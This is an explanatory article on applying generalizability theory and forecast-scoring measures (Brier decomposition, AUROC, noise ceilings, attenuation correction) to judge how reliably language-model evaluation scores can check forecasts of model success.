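# Decomposing variance in language model evaluation scores to judge how reliable success forecasts are

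## What does it mean to split the variance of an evaluation score?

Generalizability theory is a theory of measurement that psychologists developed in the 1960s for educational and psychological tests. It divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources. Researchers have begun to apply it to evaluations of language models. A model's score on a test depends on its ability, but also on the choice of questions, the wording of the prompt, and chance differences between runs. These influences matter to anyone forecasting how well a model will do, because the score is the only thing to check the forecast against.

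Suppose a model predicts that it will solve 80% of a test and then scores 65%. The model may well be overconfident, but the 15-point gap could also have other causes. If the test had only 20 questions, the choice of questions and random variation in the run together give the score a standard error of about 11 points, so another 20 questions from the same pool could easily have produced a score of 75%. With 500 questions, the standard error falls to about 2 points, which is too small for this kind of chance to explain the gap. Instructions worded in a way the model handles badly could still explain it, however many questions there are. The 80% forecast is also a single answer to one wording of the forecast question. The gap therefore mixes error in the forecast with error in the measurements, and one forecast and one score aren't enough to separate them.

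The 80% in this example is a self-forecast, a model's estimate of its own chance or rate of success, made before the attempt. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 Python coding problems, and had them attempt the problems in separate prompts. Every model overestimated its success rate. An evaluator forecast is an estimate of how the model will do, made by a person, a statistical method or another model. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examines evaluator forecasts of which new kinds of prediction problem a model will succeed on.

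Four conditions of the measurement behind the 65% score could have been different: the seed, the prompt wording, the items and the tasks. In generalizability theory, the term for such a condition is a facet. The seed is the randomness that makes the same model give different outputs to the same prompt, and one run is one draw of it. The prompt wording is one of several ways to phrase an instruction without changing the work it asks for. An item is one question or problem. A task is a group of items of one kind, such as a benchmark or a subject within it, although many papers also use the word for a single problem. No published study appears to have varied all four facets at once on both the forecasts and the outcomes, so what researchers know comes from studies of either forecasts or outcomes.

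### From one error term to several

Testing specialists long relied on classical test theory, which writes an observed score as X = T + E, where T is the true score and E is the error. In 1951 the psychologist Lee Cronbach gave test developers coefficient alpha, a formula for estimating reliability. *My Current Thoughts on Coefficient Alpha and Successor Procedures* (Cronbach and Shavelson, 2004) revisits that formula. The weakness of the classical theory is that E combines errors that have different causes and need different remedies.

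*Theory of Generalizability* (Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser, 1963) recast reliability as a matter of generalizing from one observation to a universe of observations. It covered a single facet, and *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) extended the theory to several. In the 1965 paper's example, someone is weighed at 11 in the morning in Dr. King's office, and Nurse Thompson reads the dial. The investigator who records the weight would have accepted another hour, another scale of the same type or another nurse. Time, instrument and observer are therefore facets, and each can add unwanted variation to the recorded weight.

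Most researchers date generalizability theory from the 1972 book *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam. In *Generalizability Theory References*, Brennan and Liao (2020) put its age at roughly sixty years because the research behind the book dates from the 1960s, but they accept that its beginnings could be traced to the 1920s. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001), a later standard treatment, builds on the 1972 book and describes the theory as liberalizing classical test theory.

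The central idea of the 1972 book is the universe score. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, quote its definition of the ideal basis for a decision, "the person's mean score over all acceptable observations". The term replaces "true score" because the investigator decides which observations are acceptable, so the same person can have several universe scores. Gleser and colleagues point out that a researcher who studies how weight changes from hour to hour must hold the occasion fixed, and that the differences between hours are what this researcher wants to measure. Similarly, if a company will only ever use one prompt wording, its universe contains only that wording, and it doesn't need to know how the model performs under paraphrases.

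Investigators must also choose the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores are meant to distinguish. In a school test the object is the pupils, and in a leaderboard it is the models, with items as a facet, or source of error. For a forecast of which problems a given model will solve, the items become the object, and the large differences in their difficulty count as signal rather than noise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) takes models as the object, whereas *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) takes combinations of an item and an observation, with the model as one of the facets. A reliability figure from one study therefore does not apply to the other.

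### The linear model

Take the case in which items are the object, and cross them with prompt wordings and seeds, so that the model attempts every item under every wording in every run. Write i for an item, w for a wording and s for a seed. Each score is then a sum of an overall average μ and seven effects:

X(iws) = μ + ν(i) + ν(w) + ν(s) + ν(iw) + ν(is) + ν(ws) + ν(iws,e)

Suppose the model's average score over all items, wordings and runs is 0.65. One hard item has an average of 0.40, so its main effect ν(i) is −0.25. A terse wording lowers the model's score by 0.05 on average across items, so its main effect ν(w) is −0.05. On the hard item, though, the model scores 0.10 higher with the terse wording than the two main effects predict, and this difference is the interaction ν(iw). The expected score for the pair is therefore 0.65 − 0.25 − 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.45. A single attempt scores 1 if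 it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so it differs from the expected score by +0.55 or −0.45. The terms that involve the seed account for this remainder. The last of them, marked with an e, also includes every source of error that the design leaves out.

The effects are uncorrelated by construction, and so their variances add:

σ²(X) = σ²(i) + σ²(w) + σ²(s) + σ²(iw) + σ²(is) + σ²(ws) + σ²(iws,e)

Each term on the right is a variance component, and splitting the variance of a score means estimating these seven numbers. A large σ²(w) means that some wordings lower the score on all items alike. A large σ²(iw) means that which items are hard depends on the wording, which is a bigger problem for predicting success item by item.

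The fully crossed model gives the seed more structure than it usually has. The third run on one item normally has nothing in common with the third run on another, since each is a fresh random draw. The seeds are then nested within each pair of item and wording, and the four terms that contain s collapse into a single residual. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) treats ratings by language models this way. A separate main effect for the seed makes sense only when something about a run persists across items, for instance if each run is a complete pass through the test on a different day. Items are also nested within tasks, because an algebra problem appears in the mathematics benchmark but not in the one on law.

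Investigators must also decide whether each facet is random or fixed. *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* (Huebner, Skar and Huang, 2025) explains that a facet is random if the conditions in the study represent a larger pool, and fixed if they make up the whole pool. For example, a coding benchmark is fixed for someone who cares about that particular benchmark, but random for someone who treats it as a sample of coding problems in general. At least one facet has to be random, because otherwise there is no larger pool to generalize to.

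Calling a facet random can hide substantial differences between its levels. *Knowledge without Wisdom* treats three families of prompt, including a plain prompt and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, as a sample of the strategies in common use. Three is a small sample, and asking for step-by-step reasoning may change what the model does as well as how the instruction reads. Kishore is stricter about ratings and treats a paraphrase that adds a scoring criterion as a different instrument, whose effect should not be counted in the variance between wordings.

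### Two coefficients

The standard teaching example is a hypothetical writing test in Brennan's instructional module *Generalizability Theory* (1992). Persons are the object of measurement, and essay prompts and raters are the facets. For a single person, prompt and rater, the estimated variance components are 0.25 for persons, 0.06 for prompts, 0.02 for raters, 0.15 for the person-prompt interaction, 0.04 for the person-rater interaction, 0 for the prompt-rater interaction and 0.12 for the residual.

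If each person writes three essays and the same two raters mark all of them, averaging the scores shrinks the error. It divides the variance components that involve prompts but not raters by three, those that involve raters but not prompts by two, and those that involve both by six. The variance between persons stays at 0.25, because averaging over prompts and raters does not make people more alike.

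The error can be added up in two ways, each of which leads to its own coefficient. The relative error variance includes only the interactions with persons, since only these can change how persons rank, and equals 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.09. The absolute error variance also includes the main effects of prompts and raters and their interaction (here zero), which brings it to 0.12.

Eρ² = universe-score variance / (universe-score variance + relative error variance) = 0.25 / 0.34 = 0.74

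Φ = universe-score variance / (universe-score variance + absolute error variance) = 0.25 / 0.37 = 0.68

The first is the generalizability coefficient and the second the dependability coefficient, also known as the index of dependability. They differ in how they treat shifts that are common to all objects. If one essay prompt is equally hard for everybody, every score drops by the same amount and the ranking stays the same, so Eρ² does not count the drop as error. Φ does, because each score is now too low as an estimate of what that person can do. Huebner and colleagues therefore recommend Eρ² for ranking students and Φ for judging the level a student has reached. The 80% forecast is about a level. If the test's items were unusually hard, or the wording unusually awkward, the score would fall short of the forecast even if the forecast was right for the wider universe, and ranking the models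 would not reveal the problem.

The term "generalizability coefficient" is used for more than one ratio. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* defines it, for models answering items, as the variance between models divided by the sum of that variance, the item variance and the interaction. Because the denominator includes item variance, Brennan's term for this quantity is Φ for a one-item test. Shavelson and Webb likewise used "generalizability coefficient" for both Φ and the ratio that leaves out item variance. When a paper reports a "G coefficient", the components in the denominator show which ratio it is.

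Neither coefficient measures accuracy. The Stanford chapter gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but inaccurate. Kishore built this kind of error into simulated data in which language models rated learners' written requests and gave longer ones extra credit. All the simulated raters shared the bias, so the analysis counted it as universe-score variance, which made the ratings look more dependable than they were. The usual checks of agreement with human raters did not detect it either. The bias became apparent only when Kishore tested whether the gap between the models' scores and the human scores grew with response length.

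### G studies and D studies

A generalizability (G) study estimates the variance components, and a decision (D) study uses them. Gleser and colleagues had in mind different institutions for the two studies. The publisher of a college aptitude test would run the G study, and admissions staff would use its estimates to judge how accurate their own applicants' scores are. In their usage, the D study is the collection of scores for a decision. Many later authors, including Kishore, use the term for the earlier calculation that projects how reliable a design would be with different numbers of prompts, raters or runs. This second meaning is more useful for planning an evaluation.

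The projection costs nothing once the components are in hand. Applied to Brennan's writing test, it gives the following.

| Design | Eρ² | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 essay prompts, the same 2 raters throughout | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 6 essay prompts, the same 2 raters throughout | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 3 essay prompts, a different pair of raters for each | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 3 essay prompts regarded as fixed, the same 2 raters | 0.88 | 0.86 |

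For twice as many prompts, as in the second row, classical theory's formula for lengthening a test, the Spearman–Brown formula, predicts 0.85. That is too high because classical theory has a single error term, so the formula shrinks all of the error, including the part from raters who disagree over particular persons, which more prompts don't reduce. The third row has as many ratings per person as the first, but they come from six raters instead of two, so the raters' quirks average out better. The value jumps in the last row without any new data because fixing the prompts moves the interaction of person and prompt from the error into the universe score. The result then no longer applies to any other prompt.

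Evaluators of language models often fix a facet in this way without meaning to. In Kishore's simulation, five repeated runs of one model with one prompt wording agree almost perfectly, with a median of 0.93 on Krippendorff's α, a common index of agreement. When other wordings and models count as equally acceptable, the generalizability coefficient of a single rating is 0.74. This can't be seen from the repeated runs because the quirks of that model and wording recur in every run. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of training slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, calls this the "problem of one": a design with only one condition of a facet cannot yield a variance component for that facet, and the resulting reliability figures are biased.

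*Safety Under Scaffolding* reports a D study of five real models, tested on four safety benchmarks under four scaffolds (the software around a model that organizes its work). The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, and it was projected to rise only to 0.51 with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks, six times as many combinations. The largest component, about 59% of the total variance, was the interaction of model and benchmark, so which models looked safer depended on the benchmark. With so few models, the coefficient is very uncertain (its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879), and a projection inherits all the uncertainty of the components used to calculate it.

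### Measuring the accuracy of a forecast

Calibration is how closely forecast probabilities match observed success rates. When a calibrated forecaster gives items a 70% chance of success, about 70% of them succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher forecasts than failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly picked success had a higher forecast than a randomly picked failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better.

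In the earlier example, the model forecast 80% and scored 65%. Suppose the test had 20 items, so the model solved 13. Forecaster A gives every item a 0.80 probability of success. Forecaster B gives 0.95 to ten items, of which the model solves nine, and 0.65 to the other ten, of which it solves four.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast minus success rate | 0.15 | 0.15 |
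| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.198 |
| Calibration error | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.063 |

The two forecasters are overconfident by the same amount on average, but only B's forecasts carry information about which items will succeed. The last two rows come from a decomposition of the Brier score that Murphy published in 1973 and that *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies to models' ratings of themselves. Calibration error is the mean squared gap between a forecast and the success rate of the items that received it. Resolution measures how far those success rates spread around the overall rate. The Brier score equals calibration error minus resolution plus a constant, here 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, that depends only on the overall success rate. B is slightly worse calibrated than A but has a better Brier score because its resolution is higher.

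These measures differ in which measurement errors affect them, much as the two coefficients do. AUROC depends only on how items are ranked, so a wording that lowers every item's success rate by the same few points leaves it largely unchanged, but an interaction between item and wording can distort it. Calibration and the Brier score also depend on the level of the success rates, so shifts common to all items count against the forecaster too.

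How seed variance affects a forecast's score depends on whether the target is a success rate or the result of a single run. *Position* (2026) defines calibration for a model that estimates its performance on a question before answering it. The definition uses many sampled answers to that question, each marked right or wrong, so the target is a success rate over seeds, in effect a universe score with the wording and the item held fixed. *Blind Spots* (2026) also averages the forecasts over seeds, taking the mean of five estimates per problem. It measures overconfidence against each problem's success rate over repeated attempts, but it computes the Brier score attempt by attempt, so that score still includes the randomness of single runs. If a model solves an item in half of its runs, a forecast of exactly 0.5 is correct but still gets a Brier score of 0.25.

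## How well could a perfect forecaster do?

A forecaster who knew exactly how likely a model is to solve each item would still not know how the next run will turn out. Even perfect forecasts therefore get imperfect scores, and a real forecaster's score means little until it is compared with the score a perfect forecaster would get. A correlation of 0.5 between forecasts and results is weak if 0.95 was possible, but strong if the maximum was 0.55.

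An example makes the limits easy to calculate. A model attempts items from many tasks under many prompt wordings, in repeated runs, and succeeds in 2/3 of its attempts. Each attempt scores 0 or 1, so the variance of a single score is 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.222. Suppose that it splits like this:

| Source of variance | Component |
|---|---|
| Task | 0.030 |
| Item within task | 0.090 |
| Prompt wording | 0.002 |
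| Task × wording | 0.005 |
| Item × wording | 0.015 |
| Seed | 0.080 |
| Total | 0.222 |

These variance components are invented, and measured ones vary widely between evaluations. The square roots of the invented values give typical differences in percentage points. Tasks typically differ from the overall mean by about 17 points, and items differ from their task's mean by about 30. A new wording typically shifts the score on the whole test by 4 or 5 points, and the score on a single item by about 12 more.

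### The target decides what counts as error

"How well will the model do?" can mean at least five different things, and each meaning sorts the components differently into signal and error.

| Target of the forecast | What a perfect forecaster can predict | What is left as error |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at one item | Task and item effects, plus wording effects if the wording is known | Seed, plus wording effects if the wording is unknown |
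| An item's success rate | Task and item effects | Wording effects and seed |
| A task's success rate | Task effects | Choice of items, wording effects, seed |
| The average over new tasks | The model's overall mean | Choice of tasks and items, wording effects, seed |
| A ranking of models | Differences between the models' overall means | Interactions of model with task, item and wording; seed |

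The role of the item component (0.090) differs between the rows. It is the largest predictable source of variance in which problems the model will solve, but it is only sampling error in an average over benchmarks that nobody has chosen yet.

Checking a forecast of one task's success rate with one run on 100 items from that task, all under one wording, gives an error variance of 0.00885, or a standard error of 9.4 points. The wording's main effect and its interaction with the task contribute 0.007 of this variance, which more items wouldn't reduce because they would all have the same wording. The choice of items contributes 0.090/100 = 0.0009, the seed 0.0008, and the item-wording interaction 0.00015.

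If the forecast covers only this wording, the 0.007 variance from wording no longer applies and the standard error is 4.3 points. If it also covers only these 100 items, the seed is the only remaining source of variance and the standard error is 2.8 points. The same test score can check all three forecasts, but a 10-point miss is unremarkable for the broadest and 3.5 standard errors for the narrowest.

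For an average over ten new tasks, with 100 items per task, one wording and one run, the standard error is 7.5 points. More than half of the error variance comes from which tasks happen to be picked. Using ten times as many items per task would reduce the standard error only to 7.4 points. A forecaster who sees the list of tasks beforehand can do better, because they can try to predict how the tasks will differ.

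The example has only one model, so there is nothing to rank. When models are ranked, the only error comes from items, tasks or wordings that suit one model better than another.

### The Brier floor for one attempt

A forecast of a single attempt has a limit that follows in a few lines. Let P be the model's true probability of success on a given item under a given wording, F the forecast and Y the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The forecaster's miss has two parts:

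F − Y = (F − P) + (P − Y)

Squaring this gives the square of each part and a cross term, 2(F − P)(P − Y). Over repeated runs Y averages P, and the forecast carries no information about which way a particular run will go, so the cross term averages zero. The variance of a 0-or-1 outcome with probability P is P(1 − P). That leaves

expected Brier score = average of P(1 − P) + average of (F − P)²

The first term on the right-hand side is the unpredictable part, and the second is the forecaster's own squared error. The forecaster can reduce only the second term, which it does by stating P. Any other number makes the expected score worse, and *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains that this property makes the Brier score "strictly proper".

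The textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab derives the unpredictable part from a model of how test-takers answer items, and describes it as noise present in any single graded response. It is largest, at 0.25, for items that the language model solves half the time, and zero for items that it always or never solves. In the example, the unpredictable part averages 0.080, which is the seed component, so no forecaster can expect a Brier score below 0.080 on single attempts.

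The floor is higher for a forecaster who doesn't know which wording the model will get. Suppose the model solves an item 90% of the time under one wording and 50% under another, and the two wordings are equally likely. The best forecast without knowing the wording is 0.7, and its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecaster who knows the wording would forecast 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second, for an expected score of (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. The difference, 0.04, is the variance of the two success rates. Across the whole example, the components that involve wording add up to 0.002 + 0.005 + 0.015 = 0.022, so the floor rises from 0.080 to 0.102.

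These floors change how to interpret a Brier score, because the best possible score is above zero. A forecaster who predicts a 2/3 chance of success every time has an expected score of 0.222. One who knows each task's average but can't tell the items within a task apart has an expected score of 0.192. If the forecaster doesn't know the wording, a score of 0.150 is 60% of the way from the constant forecast's score to the best possible one.

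Estimating the floor requires repeated runs of each item. With one run per item, every estimated success rate P is 0 or 1, so P(1 − P) is always zero, as if the model were perfectly predictable. Even with five runs per item, this estimate is 20% too low on average. Multiplying it by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of runs per item, removes the bias.

### Murphy's decomposition

An analyst without repeated runs can still split the Brier score with Murphy's decomposition, the source of the calibration error and resolution of forecasters A and B. It groups together all the items that received the same forecast. Call the forecast in a group f, the success rate in that group o, and the overall success rate ō. Weighting each group by its share of the items,

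Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = weighted average of (o − f)²

resolution = weighted average of (o − ō)²

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

In Murphy's formula, "reliability" is a penalty for miscalibration, so lower is better. It is unrelated to the reliability of a test, so "calibration error" is a less confusing term.

Murphy's derivation was long, but Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a much shorter one that gets all three terms by comparing Brier scores. Recalibrating the forecasts, by replacing each one with the success rate of its group, lowers the Brier score by exactly the calibration error. The uncertainty is the Brier score obtained by forecasting the overall success rate every time. The resolution is the uncertainty minus the Brier score of the recalibrated forecasts.

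Forecaster B predicted success rates of 0.95 and 0.65 for two groups of ten items whose actual rates were 0.90 and 0.40. Forecasting the actual rates would have lowered B's Brier score from 0.198 to 0.165, and the difference is the calibration error. A constant forecast of 0.65, the overall success rate, would have scored 0.2275, so the resolution is 0.2275 − 0.165 = 0.0625.

Suppose the true success rates were 0.9 for every item in one group and 0.4 for every item in the other. Then 0.165 would also be the Brier floor, and recalibration would make B a perfect forecaster. B's AUROC of 0.77 would be the best any forecaster could expect, because some items with a 0.9 success rate would still fail and some with a 0.4 success rate would succeed. The maximum AUROC depends on the whole distribution of success rates, so variance components alone don't determine it.

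They do set a limit on resolution. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) states that uncertainty minus resolution is the variance that remains in the outcomes once the forecast is known. That variance can't fall below the Brier floor, which is the variance that remains once everything knowable is known. In the worked example, when the wording is unknown, resolution therefore can't exceed 0.222 − 0.102 = 0.120, which is the sum of the task and item components. When the wording is known, the limit is 0.142.

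This limit applies to the true resolution, but the estimated resolution can be much higher when groups are small. If every item gets its own forecast and one attempt, each group's success rate is 0 or 1, so the estimated resolution equals the uncertainty, 0.222, for any forecaster, even one who picks numbers at random. Analysts usually avoid this by sorting forecasts into bins, but Siegert points out that the three terms then add up to the score of the bin averages, which generally differs from the score of the original forecasts. Siegert also warns that the overall success rate is often too easy a benchmark. For a model tested on several tasks, the task averages would be a fairer one. In the example, a forecaster who knows only that the law questions are harder than the algebra questions can get a resolution of up to 0.030.

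Calibration alone would put forecaster A ahead of B, and it can mislead about real models too. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared two ways to measure how confident models from the Qwen2.5 family are about a question. One was the confidence that the models stated in words, and the other was the agreement among ten sampled answers. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, the two came out as follows:

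| | Stated confidence | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (15 bins) | 0.037 | 0.070 |
| Resolution | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| Brier score | 0.171 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence looks nearly twice as good as agreement among samples on expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and success rate across bins. This is mostly because it stayed close to the overall success rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, it never went above 0.50 after calibration. Agreement among samples separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well, which more than made up for its poorer calibration. The uncertainty was about 0.202, and both signals removed only part of this variance. Without an estimate of the floor, nobody can say how much more could be removed.

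Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the same split to every strictly proper score for outcomes with a finite number of values, which covers partial credit as well as right and wrong. The variance components apply less directly to scores other than the Brier score, because they describe squared differences, as the Brier score does.

### The noise ceiling for success rates

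If the target is a success rate, evaluators often report a correlation instead: do the items with higher forecasts have higher success rates? Write each item's observed score as its universe score U plus an error E that is unrelated to U. A perfect forecaster states U. The covariance between U and U + E is simply the variance of U, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

r = σ²(U) / √[σ²(U) × (σ²(U) + σ²(E))] = √[σ²(U) / (σ²(U) + σ²(E))] = √Eρ²

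A perfect forecaster's expected correlation with the observed scores is the noise ceiling, which equals the square root of the generalizability coefficient. Relative error is the relevant kind here because a correlation ignores shifts that all items share. A forecaster who overestimates every item by 20 points can still reach the ceiling.

In the example, the universe-score variance for ranking all the items by success rate is 0.030 + 0.090 = 0.120. With one run under one wording, the relative error variance is 0.005 + 0.015 + 0.080 = 0.100, which excludes the wording's main effect of 0.002. So Eρ² = 0.120/0.220 = 0.545, and the ceiling is its square root, 0.74. Averaging over ten runs divides the seed component by ten. If those runs also cover five wordings, averaging also divides the two interactions with wording by five.

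| Data on each item | Eρ² | Ceiling if any wording counts | Ceiling if only the tested wordings count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 1 wording | 0.545 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 10 runs of 1 wording | 0.811 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 2 runs of each of 5 wordings | 0.909 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The bottom two designs use the same number of attempts, so this arithmetic helps in choosing a design. With a single wording, even unlimited runs would raise the ceiling only to 0.93 for a forecaster concerned with wordings in general. The right-hand column treats the tested wordings as fixed, so repeating one wording works as well as spreading the runs across several.

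Pooling tasks makes forecasting look easier. A forecaster who knows only the task averages would reach a correlation of 0.37 with single runs, half the ceiling, without distinguishing between items in the same task. When ranking items within one task, the only signal is the variance of 0.090 between items. The task-wording interaction no longer matters, since it moves all the task's items together. The ceiling for one run is then 0.70.

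Neuroscientists use the same formula to judge how well computer models predict brain recordings. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that researchers often take the reliability itself as the highest possible correlation. Reliability limits the explained variance, r², so the highest possible correlation is the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.545, that maximum is 0.74. A correlation of 0.50 is therefore 68% of the maximum, but someone who makes this mistake would calculate 92%.

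Maier and colleagues also found that common estimators set the ceiling too low in various settings. One measures noise from the variation between repeated trials and subtracts it. If the trials were run under different conditions, the subtraction also removes genuine responses to those conditions. In the terms of generalizability theory, the estimator treats the conditions as random when the target is the average over the conditions that were present. The two right-hand columns of the table differ for the same reason.

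A perfect forecaster should also do better than a repeat of the measurement. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) split its human respondents at random into halves and, within each half, ranked questions by how strongly the answers depended on ideology. The two rankings correlated at only 0.35, but a language model's predictions correlated at 0.47 with the ranking from one half. The model predicted that ranking better than the other half of the humans did because its predictions had no sampling noise of their own. Its correlation of 0.47 is still below the ceiling for predicting a half-sample with reliability 0.35, which is about √0.35 = 0.59 (the formula is only approximate for rank correlations like these).

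The ceiling also explains why two similar-sounding targets can differ greatly in difficulty. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, asked which mathematics problems a model will improve on with further training, using eighteen trained versions of two small base models. The sampled condition here is the training run, with its own data, algorithm and training seed. To estimate the ceiling, Duan split the training runs into halves, correlated each problem's average gain between the halves, and applied the Spearman–Brown formula. The ceilings were 0.95 and 0.91 for the two base models. The best signals available before training, such as a larger model's success rate on the same problem, reached correlations of 0.52 and 0.45. Squaring the ratio of correlation to ceiling shows that these signals captured 30% and 24% of the explainable variance.

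When Duan used the signals to forecast final accuracy instead of the gain from training, they captured 54% and 58%. Final accuracy depends heavily on what the base model could already do, which the signals capture easily. A forecaster tested only on final accuracy would therefore seem much better at predicting the effect of training than it is.

The ceiling can be far lower for rankings of models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports a coefficient of 0.251, which implies a ceiling of about 0.50. But the coefficient's interval allows a ceiling anywhere from 0 to 0.94, so the estimate is of little use here.

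Labels based on success rates can be unstable even when the ceiling for forecasting those rates is high. One such label marks the items that are too hard for a model. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, counted a mathematics problem as hard if a small model solved it in at most 10% of attempts. They compared the hard sets from two evaluations of the same 1,023 problems by dividing the number of problems in both sets by the number in either. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, this measure of agreement was only 0.63 to 0.73, and they project that reaching 0.90 would take 242 attempts per problem.

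A perfect forecaster would be marked wrong mostly on problems whose true success rates are near the threshold. With eight attempts, a single success already gives a measured rate of 12.5%, so a problem counts as hard only if the model fails every attempt. If the true success rate is 8%, that happens about half the time. A forecaster who correctly calls the problem hard would be marked wrong the other half of the time.

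### When the forecasts are noisy too

So far the forecaster has been perfectly consistent. Language models usually aren't: ask one for its chance of success twice, and it may give two different numbers. This noise lowers the correlation as well. Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how to allow for it, a step that Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, counts among the origins of classical test theory. The attenuation formula is

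observed r = true r × √(forecast reliability × outcome reliability)

The true r is the correlation between the forecasts and the outcomes after averaging away the noise in both. The formula follows from the definition of a correlation. If the errors in the forecasts are independent of the errors in the outcomes, they don't change the covariance, but they increase the two variances in the denominator, so the correlation shrinks. For a perfect, noiseless forecaster, the true r and the forecast reliability are both 1, and the formula reduces to the noise ceiling.

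If two sets of forecasts from the same model, for the same items, correlate at 0.50, a single set has a reliability of 0.50. Suppose the true correlation between forecasts and outcomes is 0.6. Checked against one run, with an outcome reliability of 0.545, a single set of forecasts would show a correlation of 0.6 × √(0.50 × 0.545) = 0.31. Averaging five forecasts per item raises their reliability to 0.833, and averaging outcomes over two runs of each of five wordings raises outcome reliability to 0.909. The observed correlation then rises to 0.52, although the model's ability to predict its own success hasn't changed. Results of 0.31 and 0.52 in two papers could therefore seem to conflict when the papers differ only in how much they averaged.

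Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, use the formula to set a joint ceiling for image models that predict human ratings. They trained ten versions of each model with different training seeds and took the average correlation between the versions' predictions as the model's reliability. Multiplying this by the reliability of the human ratings and taking the square root gives the ceiling. In the example with averaged forecasts and outcomes, the joint ceiling is √(0.833 × 0.909) = 0.87. The joint ceiling is appropriate for judging how well the forecaster could do at its present level of noise, and the ordinary noise ceiling is appropriate if that noise should count against the forecaster.

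Noise does not always explain weak forecasts. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models to predict their own rates of various behaviors, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. Even when the models saw the exact test items, their predictions correlated at only 0.24 with the measured rates, averaged over models and evaluations. The median prediction reached 0.27 of its noise ceiling, so noisy outcomes explain little of the shortfall. Noisy forecasts don't explain it either, because the predictions agreed well when split into halves. Blandfort and Pawar had also excluded cases where behavior was too noisy or too constant to rank, which makes the low figure more convincing.

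The formula can be reversed to estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliabilities. This works on average, but a single estimate can be far off. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80, *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* reports corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. The correction magnifies the sampling error of the observed correlation, and errors in the estimated reliabilities add further error.

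*Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* derives a standard error for the corrected correlation that includes the uncertainty of all three estimates. Assuming the estimates are independent, the standard error in the 200-item example is roughly 0.13 for single forecasts and single runs, so the corrected correlation of 0.6 could plausibly be anything from 0.35 to 0.85. Averaging the forecasts and outcomes lowers the standard error to about 0.06, which is why reducing noise is better than correcting for it afterwards.

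### Errors in common

Spearman's formula assumes that the forecasts and the outcomes have independent errors. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, worked out what happens if part of the error is common to both. Their result adds one term:

observed r = (true r + c) × √(forecast reliability × outcome reliability)

Here c is the covariance of the common error, relative to the standard deviations of the two true scores. If c is positive, noise can raise the observed correlation above the true one instead of lowering it.

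Wording can cause this. If the model sees the test prompt when it makes its forecasts, an unclear phrase might lower both the forecast and the success rate on certain items. In the example, the variance from interactions with wording totals 0.020, or 0.167 of the universe-score variance of 0.120. If wording accounts for an equally large part of the forecasts' error, and its effects on forecasts and scores are perfectly correlated, the single-run correlation is (0.6 + 0.167) × 0.522 = 0.40 instead of 0.31. Correcting it with Spearman's formula would give 0.77, well above the true 0.6.

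Whether this is a mistake again depends on the target. If the forecast is about this wording, recognizing that the phrase is unclear is part of the skill. Recognizing this inflates the result only if the claim is about the items in general. The effect also appears when an evaluator uses one past run to forecast the next. In the example, scores from two single runs correlate at 0.64 if the runs use the same wording and at 0.55 if they use different wordings.

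Using the same run for both the forecasts and the check is worse, because the luck in that run doesn't help predict anything else. An evaluator who derives forecasts from a run and checks them against the same run will get a perfect correlation without predicting anything. Partial overlap also inflates the correlation, but by less. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026), a study of brain responses to street scenes, points out that comparing each participant with a group average that includes that participant biases the noise ceiling upward. If the responses are pure noise, the correlation is still about 1/√n for n participants, or 0.32 for ten.

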